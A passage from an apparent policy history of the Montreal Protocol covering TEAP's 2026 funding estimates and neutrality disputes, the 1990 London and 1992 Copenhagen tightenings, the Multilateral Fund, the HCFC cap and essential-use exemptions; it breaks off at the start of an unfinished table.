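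Experts may overstate the difficulty of replacing a chemical if their employer sells it, or understate the difficulty if their employer sells the substitute. One protection is that experts from industry, government and academia sit on the same committees, where those from competing firms can contradict each other. The Secretariat also publishes the nomination forms that governments submit for TEAP, so that other governments can examine a candidate before the decision. Since 2019, TEAP's progress reports have had to describe what it and its committees have done to comply with their terms of reference.

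These checks leave some doubt about TEAP's neutrality. In July 2026 TEAP told delegates that the public wrongly treats all PFAS as toxic "forever chemicals", and it argued for rules that are better aligned between countries and reflect each chemical's characteristics. When the European Union questioned this, TEAP answered that it is always policy neutral. That is hard to accept in full, because calling for a particular kind of regulation is policy advice. The commercial stakes are also large, since nearly a third of the gases that the protocol controls can count as PFAS (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). TEAP may well be right about the chemistry, and its warning that PFAS rules could delay the replacement of halons is useful to the parties. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its argument comes from the evidence and how much from the industries its members know best.

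The history of CFCs suggests that feasibility estimates tend to be too pessimistic. In 1985, UNEP recounts, the debate included concerns about the lack of substitutes and the considerable expense of testing new ones for toxicity. Eleven years later, developed countries had ended almost all CFC production. This was possible partly because more than half of production had gone to uses such as spray cans, noisemakers, dust blowers and toys. Alternatives existed for these, but manufacturers had little financial reason to look for them, and some had safety concerns. Feasibility estimates made before any limit exists partly reflect how little anyone has tried to find alternatives. But limits do not always lead to a full replacement. After decades of controls on halon, the aviation industry still has no substitute that it will fit throughout its aircraft.

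### The estimate for 2027–2029

TEAP also estimates how much money developing countries will need from the Multilateral Fund, which donors refill every three years. Comparing this estimate with the amount donors agree to provide gives a clear measure of the panel's influence.

In May 2026 TEAP estimated the funding need for 2027–2029 at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. The largest part, $702 million to $1.053 billion, was for reducing HFCs. Another $451 million to $573 million was for ending the use of HCFCs, and $129 million was for national ozone offices and other standing costs. For the low figures, TEAP assumed that projects would cost what similar ones had cost before and that the HFC money would be paid out gradually. For the high figures, it used the maximum costs allowed by the Fund's guidelines and assumed that more of the HFC money would be paid out early.

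Donor countries objected to the method at the July talks. TEAP had instructions to measure the cuts from each country's baseline, the level used to calculate its limits, but Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume. The choice can change the estimates a great deal. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 units and must cut by 10 per cent, but now consumes only 850. If the cut is measured from the baseline, the country needs money to cut 100 units. If it is measured from actual consumption, the country needs nothing because it is already below its limit of 900, unless rising demand for cooling pushes its consumption back above that level.

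The donors had other complaints. Japan questioned the assumption that the 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it, and TEAP conceded that this was optimistic. Australia and the United States said that the money agreed for 2024–2026 had far exceeded what countries needed. New Zealand regretted that overestimates had left a large sum to be carried over. The United States had predicted a year earlier that the Fund's executive committee would approve little more than half of the 2024–2026 money, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

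Recipients argued that their needs were growing. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the Fund to match the needs TEAP had identified. Cuba said that fixed costs, such as training, weigh more heavily on countries that use small amounts of the chemicals. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the estimate to cover more, including digital tools, atmospheric monitoring and the recovery of used refrigerants. At the November meeting in Kigali, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, said everything else depended on an adequate and predictable sum. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reported that civil society groups there also asked for money to match African countries' ambitions.

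The July meeting asked TEAP to recalculate its estimates, using the latest reported consumption for the low one, as the donors wanted, and baselines for the high one. TEAP also had to consider more realistic timelines, past project costs and extra money for small consumers. The revised range, as allAfrica reported it during the November meeting, was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, only about 4 per cent lower at each end. Some changes may have offset others, but taking the donors' criticisms of the method into account did not make the estimate much smaller.

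The parties then agreed on far less.

| Sum | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Agreed for 2024–2026 | 965 |
| TEAP's first estimate for 2027–2029 | 1,282–1,755 |
| TEAP's revised estimate for 2027–2029 | 1,230–1,692 |
| Agreed for 2027–2029 | 695 |
| New contributions within the 695 | 360 |
| Money carried over within the 695 | 335 |

The total, which allAfrica reported after the meeting, is 57 per cent of TEAP's revised low estimate and 41 per cent of its high one. The new contributions alone are 29 per cent of the low estimate. Three years earlier, TEAP had estimated a need of about $1 billion, according to IISD (2023), and the parties agreed on nearly that much, $965 million.

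The donors had some evidence on their side. If the whole carry-over came from the 2024–2026 money, about a third of that sum went unspent. The United States had predicted that even more would be left over, but it was right to expect a surplus. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), even EIA, which wanted a generous Fund, recommended an amount comparable to the previous $965 million. That is well below TEAP's low estimate. However, money can also go unspent because projects started late, in which case the costs are still to come. National budgets were also under pressure, which would have pushed the figure down whatever the panel had calculated.

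The next few years should show which side was closer. Developing countries must end nearly all use of HCFCs by 1 January 2030 and make their first cuts in HFCs at about the same time. If they do so on $695 million, TEAP's estimate was much too high. If many of them miss their targets for lack of money, the estimate was good and the parties chose to provide less. The case shows that governments can accept TEAP as the right body to do the calculation but still dispute its assumptions for months and agree on a number it never proposed.

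### Reorganising TEAP, and the 2026 assessments

Governments have also argued for years about TEAP's structure. Britain traced the discussion back to the parties' 22nd meeting, in 2010. In 2023 the parties asked TEAP for new ways of organising its work, and in 2025 an informal group decided that the time was not right for a change. TEAP now wants to divide its 40-member committee on medical and chemical uses into two formal subcommittees. Britain and the EU support dividing it, arguing that medical and chemical work each need dedicated attention, but Britain opposes splitting the refrigeration committee.

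Some of the disagreement is about membership. Australia said that senior experts should not sit on TEAP and one of its committees at the same time. Of the six senior experts whose terms end in 2026, three (Sukumar Devotta, Bassam Elassaad and Ray Gluckman) also sit on the refrigeration committee. Senegal asked for more African members and for mentoring to prepare them, and Saudi Arabia wanted places kept for countries with very hot climates, where cooling equipment has to work harder. TEAP admitted that asking its own committees whether they should be restructured might have biased the answer. The informal group ran out of time in July, and the parties put the question on the agenda for November.

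A shortage of money may affect the panels' work sooner than any reorganisation would. The Secretariat expects its cash to fall below the required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes, and one of its options for saving money is to hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years. Australia and the United States welcomed that idea, while India and many other developing countries objected to the Secretariat's plans for fewer or online meetings. Under a two-year cycle, a finding that just missed one meeting might wait almost two years before the parties could act on it.

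The next full assessments are due in 2026, four years after the last. TEAP reported on its preparations in November 2025, and by July 2026 its committees had promised more information on inhalers, chemicals used as raw materials, and countries that consume very little of the controlled substances. TEAP expects some members to leave once the work is finished.

The findings could lead the parties to adopt new limits in 2027 at the earliest. The Secretariat has provisionally booked 25 to 29 October 2027 in Nairobi for the next Meeting of the Parties, so a government would have to submit any proposed adjustment by late April. If the parties agreed and the depositary took its usual time, the new limit would bind them around mid-2028.

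## The first tightening, London 1990

The parties first used the adjustment procedure at their second meeting, held in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. They replaced the 1987 limits on CFCs and halons with a phase-out of both by 2000 and agreed on limits for twelve more chemicals. Since 1987, scientists had measured ozone loss far from Antarctica, and the largest CFC producer had announced that it would stop making CFCs.

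### Measured losses and DuPont's reversal

In 1985 scientists published evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole and, from satellite data, of a worldwide ozone loss of about 1 per cent a year since 1979. In October 1986 NASA, the US space agency, set up the Ozone Trends Panel with UNEP, WMO and two other American agencies to check both findings. According to Watson, Albritton and colleagues in the *Introduction* to the panel's report, its more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements instead of only reviewing published papers. They also allowed for two natural cycles, in the Sun's output and in tropical winds, that raise and lower ozone.

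The panel rejected the satellite finding because part of the instruments had degraded in orbit and the earlier analysts had misjudged how fast. But instruments on the ground showed a real decline between 1969 and 1986. Over the northern latitudes that include most of the United States and Europe, ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent on average over the year, and by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent in winter. Models had predicted winter losses of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. Over Antarctica, more than half of the ozone was disappearing in spring.

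The panel was confident that man-made chlorine was the main cause of ozone loss in Antarctica. It was more careful about the north, writing that CFCs and other gases might explain the loss "wholly, or in part". According to Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, there were already preliminary signs of global depletion during the 1987 negotiations, but the negotiators did not take them into account.

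The panel reported in March 1988, and about a week later DuPont called for a total phase-out of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The American company had invented CFCs and sold about $600 million worth a year, roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Three senators had recently reminded it of its 1974 promise to stop production if CFCs proved harmful. Its chairman had replied, three weeks before the call for a phase-out, that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. By DuPont's own analysis, the 1987 limits would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, even if they took full effect in five years instead of ten.

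DuPont may also have had a commercial motive. It was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, and a phase-out would move its CFC customers to newer, more expensive products. The timing suggests that the science mattered too, since the company had refused to act until the panel reported. But it gave no date for stopping, and in January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Developed countries ended almost all production six months before that date.

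Other firms were divided. Fifteen companies that used CFCs to make foam food containers promised within weeks to switch to substitutes by the end of 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Companies that depended on CFCs in long-lived equipment feared that products already in use would be left without supplies, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. The first limit then gave firms a price incentive to switch. It took effect in July 1989, and CFC prices rose by 30 per cent within a month, according to the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

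### What the four panels reported

Governments chose a target before the expert panels, which UNEP had set up at The Hague in October 1988, had finished their reports. In the *Helsinki Declaration on the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (May 1989), which had no legal force, they agreed to phase out the five listed CFCs as soon as possible, and by 2000 at the latest. The assessment therefore did not create the demand for a phase-out, and the adjustment procedure should not get all the credit for one. Governments still needed to know which chemicals a phase-out would have to cover and how fast industry could manage it.

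The scientific panel answered the question about coverage in the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), which gives the amount of chlorine that would be in the air in 2060 under five emissions scenarios. The amount in 1989 was about 3 parts per billion, and the Antarctic hole had started to form at 1.5 to 2.

| Assumed emissions | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) |
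|---|---|
| CFCs and halons frozen at 1985 levels, other chlorine chemicals still rising | 9.2 |
| CFCs and halons cut by 50% by 2000, others still rising | 7.2 |
| CFCs and halons cut by 95% by 2000, others still rising | 5.4 |
| The same 95% cut, with two solvents held at 1985 levels in the air and no HCFCs replacing CFCs | 3.6 |
| All of these chemicals ended by 2000, including the HCFC in wide use | 1.9 |

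The two solvents were carbon tetrachloride, which factories also used as a raw material for CFCs, and methyl chloroform, a common metal cleaner. Neither was on the 1987 list. Cutting everything on the list by 95 per cent would still leave far more chlorine in the air than there was in 1989. An adjustment could therefore take the parties only about as far as the third row of the table, and they needed an amendment to go further.

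The forecasts probably underestimated ozone loss, because none of the models included the reactions on polar clouds that cause the Antarctic hole. According to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combines the findings of all four panels, each further year of CFC emissions at the then-current rate would delay chlorine's fall below 2 parts per billion by about five years. The environmental panel estimated that every 1 per cent of ozone lost would raise the incidence of non-melanoma skin cancers, the more common kind, by 3 per cent and eventually leave 100,000 more people blind from cataracts.

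The technology panel, with 110 experts from 22 countries, examined each use. It counted a cut as technically feasible if substitutes could do the job without substantially affecting the product's performance or reliability. By this standard, the world could cut the five listed CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, phase out carbon tetrachloride and cut methyl chloroform by at least 90 per cent. Spray cans could switch at once, apart from some medical products. Foam makers, who used a quarter of all CFCs, could stop almost entirely by 1995. Air conditioners in cars already on the road were the hardest case.

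For this estimate, the panel assumed that HCFCs would take over up to 30 per cent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 per cent. Nobody could yet check this, because the final toxicity results for these chemicals were at least three years away. The other 60 per cent was more secure, because it would come from changes such as cleaning circuit boards with water.

The experts disagreed about halons. Most thought fire protection could do without them by 2005. Some thought a 60 per cent cut was the most that could be achieved within five years, and that a full phase-out would be possible only if new chemicals appeared. Others thought it was too early to set any schedule.

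The economic panel had no doubt that preventing ozone loss was worth far more than it cost, though it did not try to estimate the total cost of the damage. It expected the first half of the CFC cuts to cost little or nothing. The cost of the rest was hard to estimate, and a transition much shorter than ten years would be expensive because firms would have to scrap working plant and equipment.

### The new schedules

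Delegates drafted the changes in Nairobi and Geneva in late 1989, and held their last working sessions in the ten days before the ministers arrived in London. Fifty-four parties attended the London meeting, along with 42 states that had not joined the protocol. The table compares the 1987 limits with those adopted in London for developed countries. Each figure is the share of a country's base-year production or consumption that was still allowed. The base year was 1986 for the chemicals already listed and 1989 for the new ones.

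| Chemicals | 1987 limits | London limits | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% to the end of 1994, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, 0 from 2000 | Adjustment |
| Three halons | 100% from 1992 | 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, 0 from 2000, except for essential uses | Adjustment |
| Ten other CFCs | None | 80% from 1993, 15% from 1997, 0 from 2000 | Amendment |
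| Carbon tetrachloride | None | 15% from 1995, 0 from 2000 | Amendment |
| Methyl chloroform | None | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, 0 from 2005 | Amendment |

The parties followed the panels only loosely when they set the schedules. For the five CFCs they went slightly beyond what the technology panel had called feasible, since the panel had expected a small demand to remain for five to ten years after 2000. For halons they chose a date five years earlier than the one most of the experts favoured. They could do this because they kept the right to exempt essential uses that had no adequate alternative, and gave themselves until 1993 to decide which uses those were. For methyl chloroform they were more cautious than the panel, choosing a 70 per cent cut by 2000 instead of 90 per cent.

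In one respect the new CFC schedule was looser than the old one. The 1987 treaty required a 20 per cent cut from July 1993. The London adjustments dropped this step, so the freeze continued until the end of 1994. Press reports at the time mentioned a 20 per cent cut in 1993, but in the adopted texts it applies only to the ten additional CFCs. Between July 1993 and the end of 1999, a country with a calculated level of 1,000 in 1986 could have consumed 4,750 in total under the old schedule and 2,950 under the new one. That is a reduction of 38 per cent, even though the new schedule allowed 300 more in the first eighteen months.

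The amendment also listed 34 HCFCs as "transitional substances", according to the Ozone Secretariat's text. Countries had to report how much they made and traded, but the amendment set no limits on these chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had asked for more, including a commitment to phase them out within a set period. The parties also changed the definition of production to exclude chemicals used up entirely in making other chemicals. This mattered most for carbon tetrachloride, since most of it went into making CFCs.

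### The bargain with developing countries

Tolba told the meeting that the parties in 1990 accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. But about a hundred UN member states had not joined, including India and China, which together had 37 per cent of the world's people. Their current use was small, and the technology panel expected that in 2000 refrigerators in developing countries would need CFCs equal to less than 2 per cent of the world's 1986 consumption. It also assumed that those countries' refrigerator output was growing by 30 per cent a year. If that growth continued and the refrigerators still used CFCs, it could eventually undo the cuts made elsewhere. The scientists had warned that almost any gap in participation would remove the chance of bringing chlorine below its 1989 level.

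Developing countries had reasons to hesitate. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one delegate's complaint that his country had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota. Others said they could not meet the deadlines without more money and technology. Brazil, China, Egypt and India had been working out what the change would cost them and had promised first results in time for London.

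The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of making a refrigerator without CFCs, but not the whole cost of the factory. Developed countries would pay into it according to the UN's scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income, and the money had to be additional to existing aid. An executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones would supervise the fund, and the World Bank and UN agencies would help carry out projects.

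The Fund's first budget gave countries an incentive to join the Protocol. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set it at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more as further countries became parties. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC trade at $2.7 billion a year, so the Fund at its full size, $80 million a year, equalled about 3 per cent of the trade. Even so, one major contributor, unnamed in the meeting's record, agreed on condition that the Fund created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations.

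Technology transfer was harder to settle. The companies developing the substitutes owned the patents, so governments could not simply give them away. One delegate from a developing country pointed out that rich countries had passed laws to stop the export of ozone-destroying technology but claimed to be unable to guarantee the transfer of safe technology. Another wanted the transfer to be free. After several days of sometimes heated talks, the parties agreed on a softer promise that each would take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reached developing countries quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions".

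To make up for the weakness of that promise, the parties linked it to compliance. Under the amended Article 5, developing countries' capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money and technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat. The Meeting of the Parties must then consider the case, and until it does, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country.

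Under the clause, the parties decide what to do about a country's complaint, using the same voting rule that London introduced for adjustments. A country therefore cannot excuse itself from its obligations, and donors cannot reject its complaint by outvoting the developing countries. Developing countries also kept their ten-year delay, which now applied to the new limits, so their deadline for phasing out CFCs became 2010.

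China told the meeting that it intended to join, and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said the next day that she would urge her government to do the same (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By December 1992 the British government put the Fund at $240 million (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1992), so the incentive had apparently been used in full.

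### Who wanted faster cuts

Many developed countries wanted CFCs phased out by 1997. A few days before the meeting, the European Community's position was a 50 per cent cut by 1991–92, an 85 per cent cut by 1995–96 and a phase-out by 1997, "or at least before 2000" (Hansard, 1990). The meeting accepted the latest phase-out date the Community had been prepared to consider, but not the early cuts it had proposed. The Community got the halon schedule it had asked for, and a stricter schedule than it had sought for methyl chloroform.

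The early cuts mattered more for the ozone layer than the final date did. One group of observers told the meeting that Tolba's proposals would let the world make about 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before the phase-out, and the Community's about 2 million. The schedule the parties adopted allowed developed countries a total of about five and a half times their 1986 level from 1991 to 1999. World production was about a million tonnes in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, so the outcome was close to the higher estimate. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said that delegates had focused on the symbolism of the end date and missed the chance to keep several billion pounds of CFCs out of the air.

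The parties agreed by consensus on a schedule that the slower members could accept. Thirteen countries, including West Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, promised to go further on their own. In UNEP's *Declaration on chlorofluorocarbons* (1990), they stated their determination to end CFCs by 1997. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union, France and Britain did not sign, although Britain was soon pressing for the same date in the new Community regulation.

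### How soon each part took effect

The adjustments bound every party from 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The parties had hoped that the amendment would take effect on 1 January 1992, if 20 of them had ratified it by then. Canada accepted it on the night the meeting ended, because its environment minister could do so without going to Parliament. Most governments could not act so quickly. The twentieth ratification came in May 1992, and the amendment took effect on 10 August, more than two years after the parties adopted it.

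The delay had little effect on countries that ratified early, because the amendment's first limits began in January 1993, almost five months after it took effect. Countries that had not ratified by then had no limit on methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride until they did. Scientists had only recently identified these two chemicals as part of the problem, and in their scenarios, controlling them made the difference between a rising chlorine level and a stable one.

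The amendment gave the Fund its permanent basis, but the parties also created an interim version by an ordinary decision, which needed no ratification and so could take effect sooner. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) had proposed that it run for three years from 1 January 1991. Britain's payments covered its share of the projects approved up to June 1992, two months before the amendment took effect. Without the interim fund, developing countries would have had to decide whether to join the Protocol with only a promise of funding.

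The parties also set the next revision for 1992. In that year, the adjustments committed them to review the CFC schedule with the aim of speeding it up, and the amendment committed them to consider faster cuts in methyl chloroform.

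## The second tightening, Copenhagen 1992

In London the parties asked the expert panels for new reports in time for the 1992 review, sooner than the treaty's four-year rule required. In June 1991 they also asked TEAP what it would take to end the use of controlled substances by about 1997 instead of 2000. The panels finished in November 1991, and a working group of governments discussed their findings in Nairobi in April 1992. The parties then met in Copenhagen from 23 to 25 November 1992 to decide.

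### Ozone loss in spring and summer

Earlier assessments had found ozone falling over northern countries mainly in winter, when the Sun is low and people cover up. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1991) reported significant losses in spring and summer for the first time, in both hemispheres, though not in the tropics. Satellites had measured a decline of 2.9 per cent per decade between May and August at 45 degrees north, the latitude of Turin and Minneapolis. At 45 degrees south, the summer decline was 5.2 per cent per decade.

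The scientists could partly explain why their models had missed this. Fine droplets of sulphuric acid float in the stratosphere worldwide, and volcanic eruptions add to them. Some of the same kinds of reactions occur on these droplets as on polar clouds. When modellers included these reactions, they calculated two to three times as much ozone loss at middle latitudes. The improved models reproduced most of the summer decline but only about half of the winter one.

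UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) contained a worse forecast than the one the ministers had seen in London. Even if every country obeyed the London limits, chlorine in the stratosphere would rise from about 3.4 parts per billion to 4.1 around 2000. The panel chairs expected middle-latitude ozone losses of about 6 per cent in summer and 10 per cent in winter by then.

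Not all the new evidence pointed towards stricter limits. The environmental panel now expected a lasting 10 per cent loss of ozone to cause 26 per cent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer, whereas the 1989 figure had implied an increase of at least 30 per cent. The panel lowered its estimate after experiments showed that UV-A, which ozone hardly blocks, also contributes to these cancers. Most instruments at middle latitudes also recorded falling UV-B, although ozone was thinning. They were in industrial regions, where smog and haze probably absorbed the extra radiation. The panel warned that cleaner air would remove this protection.

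### Which dates industry could meet

World consumption of CFCs was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level, and developed countries were on course to halve theirs in 1992, three years before the London limits required it. TEAP concluded that these countries could virtually end their use of all the controlled substances between 1995 and 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted the finding as "1997 or earlier" for CFCs and halons and as early as 1995 for methyl chloroform.

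The panel's conditions were that HCFCs and HFCs pass their toxicity tests and reach the market in sufficient quantity, and that companies expect a profit from making them. Thousands of small firms that cleaned metal with methyl chloroform also had to learn other methods quickly. Moving the CFC phaseout date from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars in refrigeration and air conditioning, because owners would have to refit or scrap working equipment. A date before 1997 would cost disproportionately more.

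TEAP's halon specialists did not explicitly consider ending production before 1997. They did estimate that recovering and reusing the halon-1301 already in fire-protection systems might keep those systems supplied for up to 45 years after production stopped. That estimate has held up fairly well. The committee now forecasts that supplies will run out in about 2035, 41 years after developed countries stopped production, although developing countries were allowed to go on making halon until 2010.

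The chairs then calculated what faster cuts would do to the atmosphere. They measured each option by its accumulated excess, the amount of chlorine above 3 parts per billion added up over the years. Ten years at 3.5 parts per billion would count as 5. They chose 3 because chlorine was at about that level in the mid-1980s, midway through the decade when the spring and summer losses appeared. Each extra 0.1 part per billion means roughly another 0.5 per cent of ozone lost in summer and 0.75 per cent in winter.

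| Measures | Peak chlorine (parts per billion) | Year chlorine falls to 2 parts per billion | Accumulated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| London limits | 4.12 | 2066 | 31.4 |
| CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and halons three years earlier | 3.92 | 2059 | 20.7 |
| The same, with methyl chloroform ended in 1996 | 3.87 | 2059 | 18.1 |
| The same, with tighter limits on HCFCs | 3.87 | 2052 | 14.9 |
| The same, with developing countries five years behind instead of ten | 3.87 | 2050 | 13.8 |

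Even the strictest option lowers peak chlorine by only 6 per cent, because most of the chlorine was already in the air or would soon leak from existing equipment. The main gain is a shorter period of excess chlorine. Limits on HCFCs bring chlorine back to 3 parts per billion in 2018 instead of 2031, though they do not lower the peak.

The figures assume that every country complies. They leave out bromine, so they understate the benefit of ending halons early. They also depend on assumptions about HCFCs. The scientific panel's own baseline assumed that HCFCs would not replace CFCs and that developing countries would account for a smaller share of emissions, which gave an accumulated excess of 22.7 instead of 31.4.

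### The new limits

In February 1992 President George Bush announced that the United States would stop most CFC production by the end of 1995, which made it much easier for countries to agree on a 1996 deadline. The table compares the Copenhagen and London limits for developed countries. The figures are again shares of base-year consumption or production. The Copenhagen column comes from the Ozone Secretariat's 1993 treaty handbook.

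| Chemicals | London limits | Copenhagen limits | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | 100% to the end of 1994, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, 0 from 2000 | 25% from 1994, 0 from 1996 | Adjustment |
| Three halons | 50% from 1995, 0 from 2000 | 0 from 1994 | Adjustment |
| Ten other CFCs | 80% from 1993, 15% from 1997, 0 from 2000 | 80% from 1993, 25% from 1994, 0 from 1996 | Adjustment |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 15% from 1995, 0 from 2000 | 15% from 1995, 0 from 1996 | Adjustment |
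| Methyl chloroform | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, 0 from 2005 | 100% from 1993, 50% from 1994, 0 from 1996 | Adjustment |
| HCFCs | None | Cap from 1996, falling to 0 in 2030 | Amendment |
| HBFCs | None | 0 from 1996 | Amendment |
| Methyl bromide | None | 100% of 1991 level from 1995 | Amendment |

The parties moved faster than the panels' cost estimates supported. They ended CFCs a year earlier than TEAP thought possible without a steep rise in costs, and halons three years before the earliest date its specialists had explicitly considered. The adjustments took effect in September 1993, so firms had just over three months of binding notice before the halon ban, though they had known about it since the meeting.

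Under the London schedule, a country with a calculated CFC level of 1,000 in 1986 could have consumed a total of 2,450 from 1994 to 1999. The Copenhagen schedule cut that total by 80 per cent, to 500. The real saving was smaller because developed countries were already using much less than their limits. If the country had reached 500 a year in 1992 and gone no lower until the London schedule required it, it would have consumed 1,950 from 1994 to 1999. The Copenhagen schedule would then have saved 1,450, about a quarter less than the difference between the two legal limits.

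For most of these chemicals, the existing allowance of up to 15 per cent for supplying developing countries also continued after the phase-out, so some plants stayed open.

The tightening left developing countries' obligations mostly unchanged. The London Amendment had deferred any later changes for them until a review of their situation, due by 1995, so their deadline for CFCs stayed at 2010, fourteen years after the new one for developed countries. TEAP had said that with enough money and training they could follow within five to eight years, and Mexico had promised to keep to the developed countries' schedule if it received adequate finance. In 1995 the parties set developing countries' dates ten years after those in the 1990 schedule. The chairs had calculated that a shorter delay would bring only a modest benefit, but they assumed that developing countries produced 20 per cent of emissions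 in 1991 and that all of them would keep to the limits.

The scientists had reported that cutting methyl bromide emissions from human use by a tenth could reduce stratospheric bromine enough to help the ozone layer about as much as speeding up the CFC phase-out by three years. They did not know how much of the gas came from natural sources, and the parties settled for a freeze that excluded fumigation for quarantine and before shipment. The later phase-out also had trouble with exemptions. The parties easily banned HBFCs, a family of bromine compounds that few firms made, before a market for them developed.

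### The cap on HCFCs

HCFCs posed a different problem. Industry needed them to give up CFCs quickly, but if their use grew without limit they would delay the recovery. A freeze at past use would not have worked, because countries had used few HCFCs before 1990 and needed room to switch. The parties therefore based each developed country's cap on two quantities, both weighted by ODP:

cap = 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption + 1989 HCFC consumption

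Suppose a country consumed a combined 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1989, each with an ODP of 1, and 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, with an ODP of 0.055. The first part of the cap is 3.1 per cent of 10,000, or 310. The second is 2,000 × 0.055, or 110. From 1996 its HCFC consumption could not exceed a calculated level of 420.

| From | Share of the cap | Calculated level | If the country used only HCFC-22 (tonnes) |
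|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 100% | 420 | 7,636 |
| 2004 | 65% | 273 | 4,964 |
| 2010 | 35% | 147 | 2,673 |
| 2015 | 10% | 42 | 764 |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 2.1 | 38 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the CFC group, the tonnage allowed depends on the mix of chemicals. The same 420 ODP-tonnes would allow 3,818 tonnes of HCFC-141b, used in foams, because its ODP is 0.11, or 21,000 tonnes of HCFC-123, whose ODP is 0.02. This gave governments a reason to favour the least ozone-depleting HCFC that would work.

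The cap was probably looser than it needed to be. If the country kept its 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, the remaining 310 tonnes of its cap, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, would let it replace 28 per cent of its old CFC tonnage with HCFC-141b, or 56 per cent with more HCFC-22. In 1989 industry expected HCFCs to replace 30 per cent of CFCs. That estimate fell to 24 per cent in 1991 and 11 per cent in 1992, and the actual figure in 1998 was 13 per cent, according to UNEP's 1999 ten-year review. The parties lowered the cap in 1995 and agreed on faster cuts in 2007.

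The amendment limited the consumption of HCFCs but not their production. A company could therefore make as much as it liked for export to developing countries, which had no HCFC limits yet. The trade bans on non-parties did not cover HCFCs either.

### Exemptions for essential uses

Some users could not meet the new dates. The clearest case was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. The parties applied the phase-outs to everyone, except where a meeting of the parties agreed that a use was essential. Waiting for every such product would have forced them to set a much later date for all CFCs.

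In Copenhagen the parties defined an essential use as one that society needed for health or safety, or could not function without, and that had no technically and economically feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. They would allow new production for such a use only if users had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount they needed and their emissions, and if recycled or stockpiled material could not meet the need.

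A government that wanted an exemption had to apply to the Secretariat at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on it, or six months for halons. TEAP and its specialist committees then assessed how much of the chemical the use required, for how long, and whether existing stocks could supply it, and had to report at least three months before the meeting. A working group of governments made recommendations, and the parties decided. TEAP also had to review whether uses that had already qualified should lose their exemption.

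The panel turned down most of the early requests. According to UNEP, it told governments that many were for uses where alternatives were on sale and others had adopted them. Its members had also followed up with governments to get information missing from their applications, and warned that they would not do so again.

By the late 1990s the exemption covered mainly inhalers and laboratory work. The world was still using about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. TEAP expected developed countries to need very little by 2005. Aircraft operators and other halon users without a substitute drew on existing stocks.

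This exemption stayed small partly because the applicant had to show that no alternative existed, and TEAP could point to firms in the same trade that had already switched. The same procedure would be a weaker check on a chemical with fewer proven substitutes, or one whose users all faced the same difficulty.

### What the two rounds were worth

The most direct comparison of the treaty's stages is *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*, by Slaper, Velders and colleagues (1996). They compared a world with no restrictions, one that stopped at the 1987 treaty and one that followed the Copenhagen limits. For each, they calculated how emissions would affect chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, and in turn ozone, ultraviolet light and skin cancer. The 1999 review described how chlorine and bromine levels would have changed under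 each set of rules, including London's.

| Rules | Chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
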